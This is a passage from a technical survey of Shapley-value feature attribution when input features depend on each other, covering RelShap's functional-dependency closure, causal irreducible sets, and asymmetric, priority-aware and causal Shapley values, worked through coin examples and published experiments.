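Grouping gives two dependent features a single score. If the dependence is an exact rule, we can score them separately and still avoid many impossible inputs. Suppose a bank's data has columns for age and life stage, and everyone aged 35 counts as "middle". If a coalition contains age, we know the life stage, so we can add life stage to the coalition instead of copying its value from someone else's record.

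Database researchers call such a rule a functional dependency, which Peeters and Vansummeren describe as a relation in which the values of one set of columns determine those of another. If age determines life stage, the dependency is usually written age → life stage. The arrow runs one way because we can't infer from the life stage "middle" that someone is 35.

The closure of a coalition is the coalition plus every feature that its members determine, directly or through a chain of rules. One can compute it by finding a rule whose left side is in the coalition, adding the right side, and repeating until nothing changes. A coalition is closed if it equals its closure. The Shapley formula then uses v(closure of S) in place of v(S), with every feature in the closure set to its value in the case being explained.

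Using such rules in explanations is fairly new. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reviews methods that account for known constraints on the inputs and says that finding those constraints is a major difficulty. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes constraints between features as a next step for SHAP and says that few researchers had studied domain knowledge in explanations.

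In the three-coin example, X1 and X2 determine each other, so a coalition that contains either one closes to include both.

| Present features | Closure | Value, Model A | Value, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1, or X2, or both | X1, X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X3 | X3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X3 with X1, X2 or both | all three | 1 | 1 |

Model A's scores become (0, 0, 0.5), which is correct on real data. Model B's become (1/12, 1/12, 1/3). These scores match the conditional scores because the only dependence in the example is an exact rule, which closure captures without estimating any distribution.

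Model B's scores have two faults. X2 gets as much credit as X1 although the model doesn't use it, and X3 gets four times as much as X1 although the two play the same role in the model. X3 raises the value by 0.5 whenever either copy of the first coin comes before it, which happens in two thirds of orderings. X1 raises it only when X3 is already present and X2 is not.

More copies of the first coin make this worse. With k copies in the data, X3 would score 0.5 × k/(k + 1) and each copy 0.5/(k(k + 1)). With nine copies, X3 scores 0.45 and X1 about 0.006. Someone could therefore make X1 look negligible by adding redundant columns to the table, even though the model is still X1 XOR X3.

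### Rules that run only one way

Closing coalitions doesn't remove every impossible input when a rule runs in one direction. Age determines life stage but not the reverse, so the coalition {life stage} is already closed even though a rule leads into it. The marginal method will still combine "older" with the age of a random applicant, who may be young. Connected coalitions can also produce impossible inputs.

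*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) therefore restricts the filled-in values as well as closing the coalitions. The method first collects rules from three sources. Some are declared in the database design, such as the rule that an applicant number identifies one applicant. Others follow from the query that produced the table. For example, if the query adds up each applicant's transactions, the applicant number determines the total. The software finds the rest by searching the data for columns, or pairs of columns, that always determine the value of another column. Users can then inspect the rules and choose which to apply.

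RelShap also accepts rules that depend on particular values. For example, a North American customer's currency can only be US dollars, Canadian dollars or Mexican pesos, and at most one of the columns "male", "female" and "nonbinary" can equal 1.

For each coalition that the Shapley estimator evaluates, RelShap computes the closure and fills in the remaining features from the data, allowing only combinations that satisfy the rules. If a filled-in value breaks a range restriction, RelShap can move it to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the life stage is "middle" and that stage starts at 18, an age of 16 becomes 18. This can leave too many applicants exactly at the boundary, so RelShap can instead pick a random allowed value from the data.

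An optional setting traces each row back to the original database. If only one applicant is 35, that age identifies the applicant, so RelShap also adds the applicant's employment and transaction total to the coalition. If two applicants share an age, the setting's relaxed version adds only the features whose values they also share.

This setting gives a lot of credit to features that identify people. When {age} closes to the full coalition, its value is the actual prediction, whether or not the model uses age. If every feature identified the applicant by itself, the first feature in each ordering would receive the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so all the features would have equal scores.

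### The rejected loan applicant

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with the failed loan application of a self-employed 35-year-old whose transactions total 119. KernelSHAP ranks life stage first, with a score of +0.2299. Some of its inputs combine age 35 with the life stage "older", copied from a 63-year-old. RelShap corrects the life stage to "middle" but still takes the employment status and transaction total from the 63-year-old. Life stage then scores exactly 0, and age ranks first.

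Lee and colleagues caution that this zero need not occur in other cases. Under the rule age → life stage, life stage adds nothing in the half of all orderings where age comes first, because the coalition already includes life stage. In the other half, life stage comes first and can still change the value by narrowing the possible ages. In this example, those changes must also have been zero or cancelled out.

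*RelShap* handles the coalition {life stage} in two ways. Its formal definition allows only ages that fit the life stage. A worked example in an appendix draws age from the whole dataset, which brings back impossible inputs. The results below, where RelShap has no violations, hold only under the formal definition.

### Merging coalitions leaves the scores alone

After closing, {age} and {age, life stage} have the same value, so RelShap evaluates the model for one of them and reuses the result for the other. By Proposition 1 in *RelShap*, this reuse changes no Shapley score. The proof groups the terms of the Shapley sum into classes of equivalent coalitions. Adding feature i changes the value by the same amount for every coalition S in a class, because the closure of S with i added depends only on i and the closure of S. We can therefore compute the change once and multiply it by the total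 weight of the class.

Every coalition keeps its weight in this calculation. The proposition compares RelShap with and without reuse, and doesn't imply that RelShap agrees with ordinary SHAP. They differ in Model A, where closing {X1} lowered that coalition's value from 5.5 to 0.5 and changed the scores.

The coalition also has to be closed before the missing features are filled in. Suppose we instead kept only the records whose life stage fits age 35. The filled-in employment status would then come only from middle-aged people. If life stage were already in the coalition, no record would conflict with the rule, and employment status could come from anyone. The coalitions with and without life stage could then have different values, so merging them would change the scores.

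For a single rule from the features L to the features R among u features, the number of closed coalitions is

2ᵘ − 2^(u − |L|) + 2^(u − |L| − |R|).

With the four features of the loan example and the rule age → life stage, this gives 16 − 8 + 4 = 12. Most datasets have too many coalitions to evaluate them all, so the saving depends on how often a random sample hits the same class. If a sampled coalition falls in class C with probability q(C), the expected number of distinct classes among M samples is

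the sum, over all classes C, of [ 1 − (1 − q(C))ᴹ ].

Predictions based on this formula had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured savings. With KernelSHAP and an XGBoost model, reuse cut the time per explanation from 20.0 to 12.1 seconds on telephone customer data. On German Credit, where few coalitions coincide, the extra bookkeeping raised the time from 0.76 to 1.55 seconds.

### Irreducible sets in causal models

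Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use a causal graph to merge coalitions that have the same value. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the average outcome when we intervene to set the features in S to their values in the case being explained. Suppose tutoring affects a student's admission only through their exam mark. If we set the mark, also setting the hours of tutoring makes no difference, so the coalitions {mark} and {tutoring, mark} have the same value.

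The basis of a coalition contains the members that can affect the outcome through a path that avoids the other members. The closure of a coalition adds every feature whose paths to the outcome all pass through the coalition. In the example, {tutoring, mark} has the basis {mark}, and {mark} has the closure {tutoring, mark}. All coalitions between a basis and its closure have the same value. A coalition is irreducible if it is its own basis, and each class of equal coalitions contains exactly one irreducible coalition.

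RelShap closes a coalition by adding the features that the coalition determines, such as life stage when age is present, whereas Witter and colleagues close it by adding causes that the coalition has cut off from the outcome.

For d features, the number of irreducible sets, r, ranges from d + 1 to 2ᵈ, counting the empty set. If 20 features form a single causal chain leading to the outcome, each coalition's value depends only on its last member in the chain, which leaves 21 values to compute instead of more than a million. If every feature affects the outcome directly, no two coalitions merge.

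The algorithm lists the classes without checking every coalition. It starts from the full set and searches the graph for its basis. Removing any one member of the basis leaves another closed set, and repeating this reaches all of them. Computing the exact scores takes time proportional to r(d + e + T), where e is the number of edges and T is the time for one evaluation. Across 156 datasets, r was often well below 2ᵈ. Witter and colleagues learned these graphs from the data and chose datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition, so the results may not carry over to larger problems.

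### Deleting coalitions forces a choice about what replaces them

If we delete coalitions instead of merging them, the remaining values no longer determine the Shapley scores. In *A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems*, Černý (2025) compares ways of handling the missing coalitions. The R-value sets the dividend of every missing coalition to zero, so the coalition's value is only what its smaller subsets account for. The uniform-dividend value (UD-value) treats coalitions as indistinguishable if the same known coalitions contain them, and gives them equal dividends.

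Applied to Model B, with only the four closed coalitions known, these methods give the following scores.

| Treatment of the other four coalitions | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the closure | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Zero dividends (R-value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Equal dividends (UD-value) | 5/36 | 5/36 | 2/9 |

All three agree on the closed coalitions and give the correct (0, 0, 0.5) for Model A. They differ on Model B only because they make different assumptions about the coalitions they don't evaluate.

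Černý considers the R-value suitable when the missing coalitions can't form and the UD-value suitable when they can form but have unknown values. The UD-value is the average Shapley value over all games that match the known values and have no negative dividends. Neither description fits {X1}, since the rule X1 → X2 determines its value. The first row of the table is therefore the best justified, but it still can't show that Model B uses X1 and not X2.

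### The planted-error test

Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on a predictor that behaves much like Model A and has two inputs, age and life stage. On valid inputs, it outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. On impossible combinations, it adds an error that depends on life stage and is multiplied by a strength from 0 to 10. The error never occurs on real data, so the researchers expected a good explanation to rank age above life stage at every strength.

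They measured how many coalitions led to a violation of the rule age → life stage:

| Method | Coalitions with violations |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Conditional SHAP estimates conditional values, and ManifoldShap keeps inputs within an estimated region of realistic data. Their remaining rule violations come from estimation errors, since an exact version of either method would never produce an impossible combination of age and life stage.

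KernelSHAP ranked life stage first more often as the planted error grew. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap were less sensitive to the error's strength but still ranked life stage first in a substantial share of cases. RelShap always ranked age first. In further tests with four features, and with planted errors on two real datasets, RelShap's scores stayed the same at every error strength once it had all the relevant rules, while the other methods' scores shifted.

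This is good evidence that RelShap keeps impossible inputs out, provided the rules are right. It is weaker evidence that RelShap finds the feature the model uses. Since {age} has the same value as both features together, a short calculation gives

score of age − score of life stage = v(both) − v(life stage).

If life stage alone gives the full prediction, the two features get equal shares. If it moves the value only part of the way to the prediction, age gets the larger share. So the test used a model where the right answer was the feature RelShap tends to favour.

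The formula also predicts ties in this test. In the example data, applicants in their twenties are "young", a 54-year-old is "middle" and a 63-year-old is "older". For "young" and "older" applicants, the label is therefore enough to tell whether they are over 50, so the scores should be equal. Lee and colleagues report that age always had the larger score and do not mention ties.

### Reversing the test

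Now suppose the model uses only life stage. Age determines life stage, so {age}, {life stage} and both together all have the same value. Each feature therefore gets half the credit, even though the model ignores age. How RelShap fills in age makes no difference here.

The experiments in *RelShap* don't include this reverse test, but an appendix contains a formula that gives the result. In its example, X1 is a whole number from 1 to 8, X2 is half of X1 rounded up, and the model outputs αX1 + βX2. The appendix gives these scores under the rule X1 → X2:

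X1: α(X1 − 4.5) + (β/2)(X2 − 2.5)

X2: (β/2)(X2 − 2.5)

When α = 0, the model uses only X2. For the case (8, 4) with β = 1, the output is 1.5 above average and each feature scores 0.75. The marginal method instead gives X1 0 and X2 the full 1.5, which correctly describes the formula. This works because a linear model behaves the same way on impossible inputs as on real ones.

Whether it is an error to give age half the credit depends on what the reader wants to know. An inspector looking for age discrimination may want to see age in the explanation, since life stage is a stand-in for age. A developer deciding which columns the model needs would wrongly conclude that it uses both age and life stage. RelShap fails the reverse case by the standard of the planted-error test, in which the only feature the model uses should rank first.

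### How often ordinary explanations break the rules

Lee and colleagues also counted violations on nine datasets. The table gives the share of coalitions for which KernelSHAP broke at least one rule, first counting only functional dependencies among the features and then every kind of rule available for each dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Functional dependencies | Violations, dependencies only | Violations, all rules |
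|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 9 | 4 | 56% | 89% |
| Churn (telephone customers) | 20 | 29 | 96% | 96% |
| Churn Modelling (bank customers) | 11 | 45 | 90% | 90% |
| German Credit | 20 | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| SpeedDating | 121 | 58 | 89% | 92% |
| TPC-H (suppliers) | 22 | 426 | 99% | 99% |
| UW-CSE (university students) | 7 | 6 | 6% | 11% |
| MovieLens 20M | 5 | 3 | 88% | 88% |
| Synthetic loans | 11 | 19 | 80% | 92% |

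Rule-breaking inputs are common, but these percentages partly reflect the number of rules. On the supplier data, nearly every coalition breaks at least one of the 426 dependencies, while about 16% of individual checks fail. A violation also matters only if it changes the model's output.

Enforcing the functional dependencies often changed the explanations. The average Jaccard distance between the old and new lists of the top three features was 0.45, or roughly one feature replaced per explanation (replacing one of three gives 0.5). In most settings, more than half of the changes were larger than Lee and colleagues expected from random variation between runs. These datasets have no known correct scores, so the results don't show whether the new explanations are better.

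### False rules in small samples

RelShap assumes that the rules it receives are true, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset can suggest false ones. We can calculate how easily this happens. Let feature B be a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with feature A, in a table with n rows and k distinct values of A. The rule A → B holds by accident if all rows with the same value of A also have the same value of B. The first row for each value can have any B, and the remaining n − k rows must match, so the probability is

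2^−(n − k).

With 140 rows, as in the university data, and 138 distinct values of A, the probability that the rule holds by chance is 1/4. If A never repeats a value, the rule always holds. Rules with two features on the left are more likely to hold by chance because pairs of values repeat less often, and 20 features allow 3,420 such rules. All six dependencies found in German Credit have two features on the left, so some may be accidental.

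The supplier data may have the same problem. It has one row per supplier, and many of its columns are totals and averages that may rarely repeat. Of its 426 dependencies, 106 have a single feature on the left. Five columns with no repeated values would each determine the other 21, giving 105 such rules, and the rule that a nation determines its region would make 106. This is only a guess from the count, but it shows how a few columns that happen to have unique values can produce many rules.

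False rules can badly distort the scores. Suppose we add a column T of random numbers, all different, to the coin data. Model B ignores T, but T appears to determine all three coins, so any coalition containing it closes to the full set. The scores for the case (1, 1, 0) become 1/24 for X1, 1/24 for X2, 1/8 for X3 and 7/24 for T, which gives T more than half of the credit. An ordinary marginal explanation would give T zero, so a user who doesn't remove the false rules may be better off without closure.

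### Strong dependence that is not exact

A functional dependency allows no exceptions. If X1 and X2 disagreed in one row out of a thousand, perhaps because of a typing error, an exact search would find no rule between them. Every coalition would then keep its marginal value, and Model A's scores would change from (0, 0, 0.5) back to about (2.5, −2.5, 0.5).

RelShap can also accept approximate rules, although all its experiments use exact ones. It measures a rule's error by grouping the rows by their values on the left side of the rule and computing the share of groups with more than one value on the right. One bad row can therefore produce a large error when the left side has few values. X1 has two values, so a single bad row among a thousand makes one of the two groups fail, for an error of 50%. If a rule based on age covers 60 ages, the same mistake produces an error of less than 2%.

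*Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2017) proposes a measure that might suit this purpose better. It is based on the fraction of information that one set of features provides about another, corrected so that sparse data doesn't produce spurious dependencies. It would help with false rules as well as near misses. But accepting an approximate rule means treating its real exceptions as impossible, and an auditor may specifically want to know how the model behaves on those exceptions.

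Most dependence between features isn't close to a rule. Income tends to rise with age, but age doesn't determine income. Closure doesn't require such features to be in a coalition together, so RelShap can still combine a 22-year-old's age with a 60-year-old's income.

### When the model has no output for an impossible input

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the model gives no output for an impossible input, unlike the earlier examples, where it gives one, however meaningless. A bank rarely checks women's credit, and an applicant needs a check to get a loan. The features are gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a credit check. The model's output is the average loan outcome for people with a given combination of these features. Only people with bad credit can fail the check, so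 there are no outcomes to average for people with good credit and a failed check.

Alice and Bob both have bad credit, but only Bob failed a check. Urbaniak and colleagues first use a version of SHAP that fills in each absent feature separately. Even the empty coalition then gives a weight of about 14% to the impossible combination, so that coalition's value is undefined. Every feature's Shapley score depends on the values of all coalitions, so all of Alice's and Bob's scores are undefined too.

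Copying the absent features together from one person, as in the coin example, gives Alice a complete set of scores. It doesn't give Bob one, because the coalition {failed check} keeps only his failed check, and good credit may be copied from someone else. Urbaniak and colleagues get the same pattern with Causal SHAP, which fills in absent features using a causal model. Alice's scores exist, but two of Bob's eight coalitions have no value, so none of his scores exist.

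No functional dependency covers this case, because a failed check implies bad credit but people without a failed check may have good or bad credit. RelShap could use the rule as a restriction on particular values, but someone would have to declare it, because RelShap's search of the data derives such restrictions from functional dependencies.

Under the rule, {failed check} takes the value of {credit, failed check}, and {gender, failed check} takes the value of the full coalition. If we keep the Causal SHAP values for Bob's other coalitions, his scores for the chance of getting a loan are +0.08 for gender, −0.16 for credit and −0.15 for the failed check. They add up to the difference between his 5% chance and the average of 28%. The failed check scores almost as much as bad credit, largely because adding it before credit also reveals the bad credit.

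## Admitting only coalitions that respect causal order

Under the rule age → life stage, closure repaired the coalition {age} but not {life stage}, because life stage doesn't determine age. A causal-order rule excludes {life stage}. Age is a cause of life stage, so life stage may join a coalition only if age is already in it.

Game theorists call such a requirement a precedence constraint. A coalition is admissible if it contains all the known causes of its members. In the queue analogy, every known cause must come before its effects, and the scores are averages over the orderings that satisfy this rule.

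In the three-coin example, X1 and X2 record the same flip, so neither causes the other. To apply the causal rule, suppose instead that one record is a copy of the other. If X1 is the original (X1 → X2), the rule excludes the coalitions {X2} and {X2, X3}, and three of the six orderings remain: X1 X2 X3, X1 X3 X2 and X3 X1 X2. If X2 is the original, X1 and X2 swap roles.

### The Faigle–Kern value

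Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern defined a Shapley value for games with precedence constraints in 1992. It gives every permitted ordering the same weight. As with the ordinary Shapley value, one can collect the orderings that put the same players ahead of player i. If e(S) is the number of permitted orderings of the players in S, then

φᵢ = the sum, over every admissible coalition T in which i can arrive last, of

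[ e(T without i) × e(players outside T) / e(all players) ] × [ v(T) − v(T without i) ].

With X1 → X2, for instance, X2 joins {X1} with a weight of 1/3 and {X1, X3} with a weight of 2/3.

*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) sets out the axioms behind this formula. The first is linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. The second, the carrier axiom, combines efficiency with the null player property. The third replaces symmetry, which *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) points out is too weak to determine a unique value in these games.

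The replacement axiom uses a player's hierarchical strength in a coalition S, which is the share of permitted orderings in which that player arrives last among the members of S. In a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of S and 0 otherwise, the axiom requires the scores of S's members to be proportional to their hierarchical strengths.

Suppose a game is worth 1 only when all three coins are present. The ordinary Shapley value gives each coin 1/3. If X1 → X2, X1 must come before X2, which leaves three orderings. X2 comes last in two of them and X3 in one, so the scores are (0, 2/3, 1/3). X1 is as necessary as the others but gets 0 because it can never complete the set.

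### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) brought precedence constraints into feature attribution. The orderings can have any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player property, but they satisfy symmetry in general only if all orderings have equal weight.

Frye and colleagues give up symmetry deliberately, because it forces two features that carry the same information to share the credit equally. They argue that if one feature is known to produce the other, a user may prefer to give all the credit to the cause. Their "distal" explanations do this by giving equal weight to the orderings that put known causes before their effects and no weight to the rest. The result is the Faigle–Kern value. "Proximate" explanations put the effects first instead. Neither kind needs a complete causal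 graph, since a user who knows of only one causal relation can impose that one alone.

The method also depends on the conditional value function, which Frye and colleagues use throughout because they think causal knowledge can't help "without first getting the correlations right". Their example is a marginal splice that joins "never married" to "husband". The conditional values, not the ordering, prevent that splice, as the coin example shows.

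| Filling-in | Constraint | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |
| Marginal | X1 before X2 | (5, −5, 0.5) | (1/6, 0, 1/3) |
| Marginal | X2 before X1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/3, 0, 1/6) |
| Conditional | none | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/3) |
| Conditional | X1 before X2 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/6, 0, 1/3) |
| Conditional | X2 before X1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1/6, 1/3) |

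With marginal values, requiring X1 to come first doubles Model A's false scores. X1 then always joins before X2, so it receives the false 5 in every ordering instead of half of them.

Putting X2 first gives Model A the right scores, but only by luck. The coalitions {X2} and {X2, X3} still give the model the impossible pair (0, 1) half the time, but Model A adds the 10 only for (1, 0). If it added the 10 for (0, 1) instead, this ordering would produce the doubled error and the other ordering would look correct. With conditional values, Model A's scores are right whatever the order.

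### Shared information goes to the first feature, joint effects to the last

In the last row of the table, X1's influence is hidden. Model B uses X1 and ignores X2, but X1 scores zero and X2 scores 1/6. This happens because X2 always enters the coalition first and reveals the value of X1, so adding X1 contributes nothing more.

The same thing happens to any feature whose causes determine it exactly. All its causes are present before it joins the coalition, so with conditional values adding it changes nothing, and it scores zero for every model and prediction. For the earlier model that uses only life stage, the distal explanation gives all the credit to age, whereas RelShap divided it equally between age and life stage.

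Defenders of the method would reply that this is intended, because they take a score to measure where the information behind a prediction originates, not which column the model uses. That is sensible if the question is about root causes. A bank's model might not use sex at all but rely on occupation and working hours, which differ between men and women. Someone investigating discrimination through such proxies would want sex to get a nonzero score, while an auditor checking whether the model uses a prohibited column would want the score to be zero.

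The reply doesn't cover joint effects, for which the bias is against root causes rather than toward them. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that computes the XOR of two independent coins. When the output is 1, each coin scores 1/4. If someone then declares that the first coin causes the second, with a causal strength of zero, the data and the model are unchanged. But the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first coin, the supposed root cause, and 1/2 for the second.

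Frye and colleagues say that the ordering gives causes scores at least as high as they would get without it, but XOR is a counterexample. A cause's score rises if the cause mostly shares information with its effects and falls if it mostly interacts with them.

In Model B, X3 is independent of the other two coins, so the data can't show where it belongs in the causal order. The conditional scores are (1/4, 1/4, 0) if a user puts X3 before both of the other coins and (0, 0, 1/2) if the user puts it after both. A mistaken belief about the order can therefore change X3's share of the credit from none to all.

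### Income, admissions and brain signals

Frye and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education, marital status and occupation. They averaged the scores over many people, so that each feature's average represents its share of the model's accuracy.

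The marginal scores showed that the network depended more on marital status than on "relationship", a column with values such as "husband". The two columns had equal conditional scores because they are so closely related. Sex had a fairly small score under the symmetric methods but the largest score of any feature under the asymmetric one, which attributed roughly 3% of the model's accuracy to it. That is considerable, since a model can be right about 76% of people without using any features, by always predicting the more common income class.

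This early experiment shows that sex predicts a good deal of what the network uses, but not how much the network depends on the sex column itself. Sex could also get a large asymmetric score in a model without that column.

Another experiment tested for direct discrimination in simulated college admissions. Women mostly applied to the more competitive department, so 62% of men and 38% of women got in. Frye and colleagues treated the choice of department as a legitimate reason for the difference, so they let gender join a coalition only after department, even though gender influenced that choice. In a second dataset, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. Gender's score was close to zero for the first dataset and clearly positive for the second, whereas symmetric scores would generally be nonzero for both.

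The result depends on which features the user declares legitimate. Suppose X1 in Model B records race, and X2 is a lawful feature that matches it exactly. If X2 comes first in the ordering, race receives an attribution of zero even though the model uses race directly. A company could therefore conceal direct discrimination by declaring a close proxy for race legitimate.

For time series, the natural order is time. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 steps. The asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the symmetric ones stayed within a factor of ten. The early steps scored highly because they came first, since each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity and any part of it would have been about as informative as any other.

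The running total of these scores closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first t steps. This supports a narrower use of the method: estimating how much accuracy a model would lose without its later features.

### Genes and disease state

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, defend asymmetric values for a case where the order is fairly plausible. Doctors often combine thousands of gene measurements with a few clinical facts, such as how advanced a cancer is. Removing the genes from such a model usually costs little accuracy, which may suggest that genes don't matter. The objection of van de Wiel and colleagues is that genes affect the disease state, which then stands in for them when they are removed.

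The study used data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 676 for training the models and 169 for testing them. The gene group contained the activity of 500 genes, a standard molecular subtype and a tumour stage predicted from the genes. The other features were the actual tumour stage, gender, age and the side of the tumour. The gene group had to join a coalition before the actual tumour stage, while gender, age and tumour side could join at any point.

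The best model, a random forest, had a C-index of 0.754. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of risk, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how the 0.254 above guessing is divided among the features.

| Features | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
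| Side of tumour | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A model without the genes reached 0.731, only 0.023 lower than with them. The genes' contribution is therefore 0.023, 0.130 or 0.173, depending on the method. A hospital that already knows the tumour stage needs the 0.023 figure to decide whether to pay for gene tests. A biologist who wants to credit genes for their effect on tumour stage might prefer 0.173.

The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 comes from removing the orderings in which tumour stage had already supplied some of the same information, so it isn't independent evidence that genes cause the outcome. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against a causal reading without further assumptions. They also had to estimate the conditional values from ten summary components of the genes, which captured about half the variation in gene activity.

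Like Frye and colleagues, they reject marginal values here, arguing that a method that accounts for direction should also account for correlation. They also speed up the calculation by working with coalitions instead of orderings. In one of their examples, three of the nine features must enter in a fixed sequence, which leaves 60,480 orderings but only 256 admissible coalitions.

### Hard and soft priorities

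*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows both hard priorities, which are precedence constraints that rule out some orderings, and soft priorities, which make some of the remaining orderings more likely. Soft priorities are useful because a user may only want some features or data to tend to come later, perhaps because they are less trustworthy.

Each player i has a positive weight λᵢ. The method builds an ordering from the back. At each step, the candidates for the last remaining place are the players with no effects among those still unplaced. The probability of an ordering is proportional to the product, over all steps, of

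λ of the chosen player × number of candidates / sum of the candidates' λ.

Players with larger weights tend to come later. With equal weights, every factor is 1 and the method reduces to the Faigle–Kern value. If the formula left out the number of candidates, equal weights would not always make the permitted orderings equally likely.

In the coin example with X1 → X2, suppose X3 has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. The orderings X1 X2 X3, X1 X3 X2 and X3 X1 X2 then have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Model B's scores change from (1/6, 0, 1/3) to (0.05, 0, 0.45). A soft preference can therefore hide most of X1's influence without excluding any of these orderings.

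Lee, Liu and colleagues derive the restriction to permitted orderings from five axioms. Three are efficiency, linearity and the null player property. The fourth requires that no player score below zero in a game where adding players never lowers the value. The fifth, maximal support, concerns games that are worth 1 only when every member of an admissible coalition is present. In these games, any member that causes another member must score zero. This explicitly rules out crediting a cause for an interaction with its own effect.

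That is easier to defend when the players are pieces of training data and the "effects" are copies. The main experiment divided credit for a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits among eight providers with 100 examples each. One provider owned the original images, another altered them, and four used them to train image generators. The last two copied existing images, and one of these providers gave its copies false labels.

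| Provider | Ordinary Shapley | Hard priorities | Hard and strong soft priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Altered images | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Copier | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Copier with false labels | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

The copier's ordinary Shapley value was almost as high as the owner's. Precedence constraints removed this reward for copying. The owner's score is the same in the last two columns because the owner's images always come first, so the score is the value of those images alone.

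Lee, Liu and colleagues also returned to the census data, with a similar network and an approximate conditional value function. They replaced the simple order used by Frye and colleagues with a more detailed graph of 26 precedence constraints, and the scores changed noticeably. They developed the graph with suggestions from ChatGPT and don't present its constraints as causal claims. When they then added or removed one constraint at a time, most changes shifted the scores by less than 5%, but a few shifted them much more.

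They also varied each feature's weight from 1/256 to 256, which they call priority sweeping. Age, sex and race lost credit when they came later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained it. The capital gains feature first lost credit and then regained it. It contributed least when marital status was already present and capital losses were not, and most when capital losses were present and marital status was not. A sweep can show users that a score depends heavily on the assumed order, but it can't show which order is right.

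### Causal Shapley values keep every ordering

Heskes and colleagues propose using the causal graph to fill in absent features instead of restricting the coalitions. Their value function is

v(S) = the average of f(X) after an intervention sets the features in S to their values in x.

Intervening on a feature changes its effects but not its causes. Turning up the heating warms a room, but pushing up a thermometer's needle doesn't. If a feature outside the coalition is an effect of features inside it, it therefore takes values that fit those causes. If it is a cause of them, it keeps its usual distribution. Witter and colleagues' irreducible sets, described earlier, make it possible to compute a closely related value exactly.

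Heskes and colleagues illustrate the differences with a linear model that uses only X2 and outputs βx₂. Both features have mean zero, X1 causes X2, and the mean of X2 given x₁ is αx₁.

| Method | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | βx₂ |
| Causal, all orderings | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| Asymmetric, X1 first | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

The causal value gives the root cause half of its indirect effect, while the asymmetric value gives it all of that effect. In an experiment on bicycle rentals in Washington, Heskes and colleagues compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal scores attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, and asymmetric scores mainly to season. Causal scores credited both features, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

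They find the causal explanation the most natural and cite theories of how people assign causes, but leave testing whether people agree to future user studies. They also accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when events have a clear order in time. Their method avoids the jump in the XOR example, since adding a causal link of zero strength doesn't change what an intervention does.

It doesn't always avoid impossible inputs, however. The result for the coins depends on the causal story.

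| Causal story | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |
| X2 causes X1 | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/3) |
| A hidden flip causes both | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |

If X1 causes X2, both models get the right scores. If X2 causes X1, setting X1 to 1 leaves X2 random, and Model A receives the pair (1, 0) again. The last row is the original example, where both coins record one flip. Setting one record does not affect the other, so the causal values equal the marginal ones.

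The ordering has a use not covered in the earlier comparison. Heskes and colleagues prove that if causes always come before their effects and there is no hidden common cause, intervening on the present features gives the absent ones the same distribution as observing them. Interventions then never produce an impossible input, and one can fill in the absent features by working forward through the causal graph. The drawback is the hidden influence described above.

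Causal values also require more knowledge. For features that depend on each other without a known direction, the user has to say whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values partly because doctors often don't know this.

### Intervening on edges

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that asymmetric values give a cause no credit for its interactions with its effects. If X1 influences both X2 and the output, the link from X1 to X2 must come before X2's influence on the output, but X1's direct influence on the output need not.

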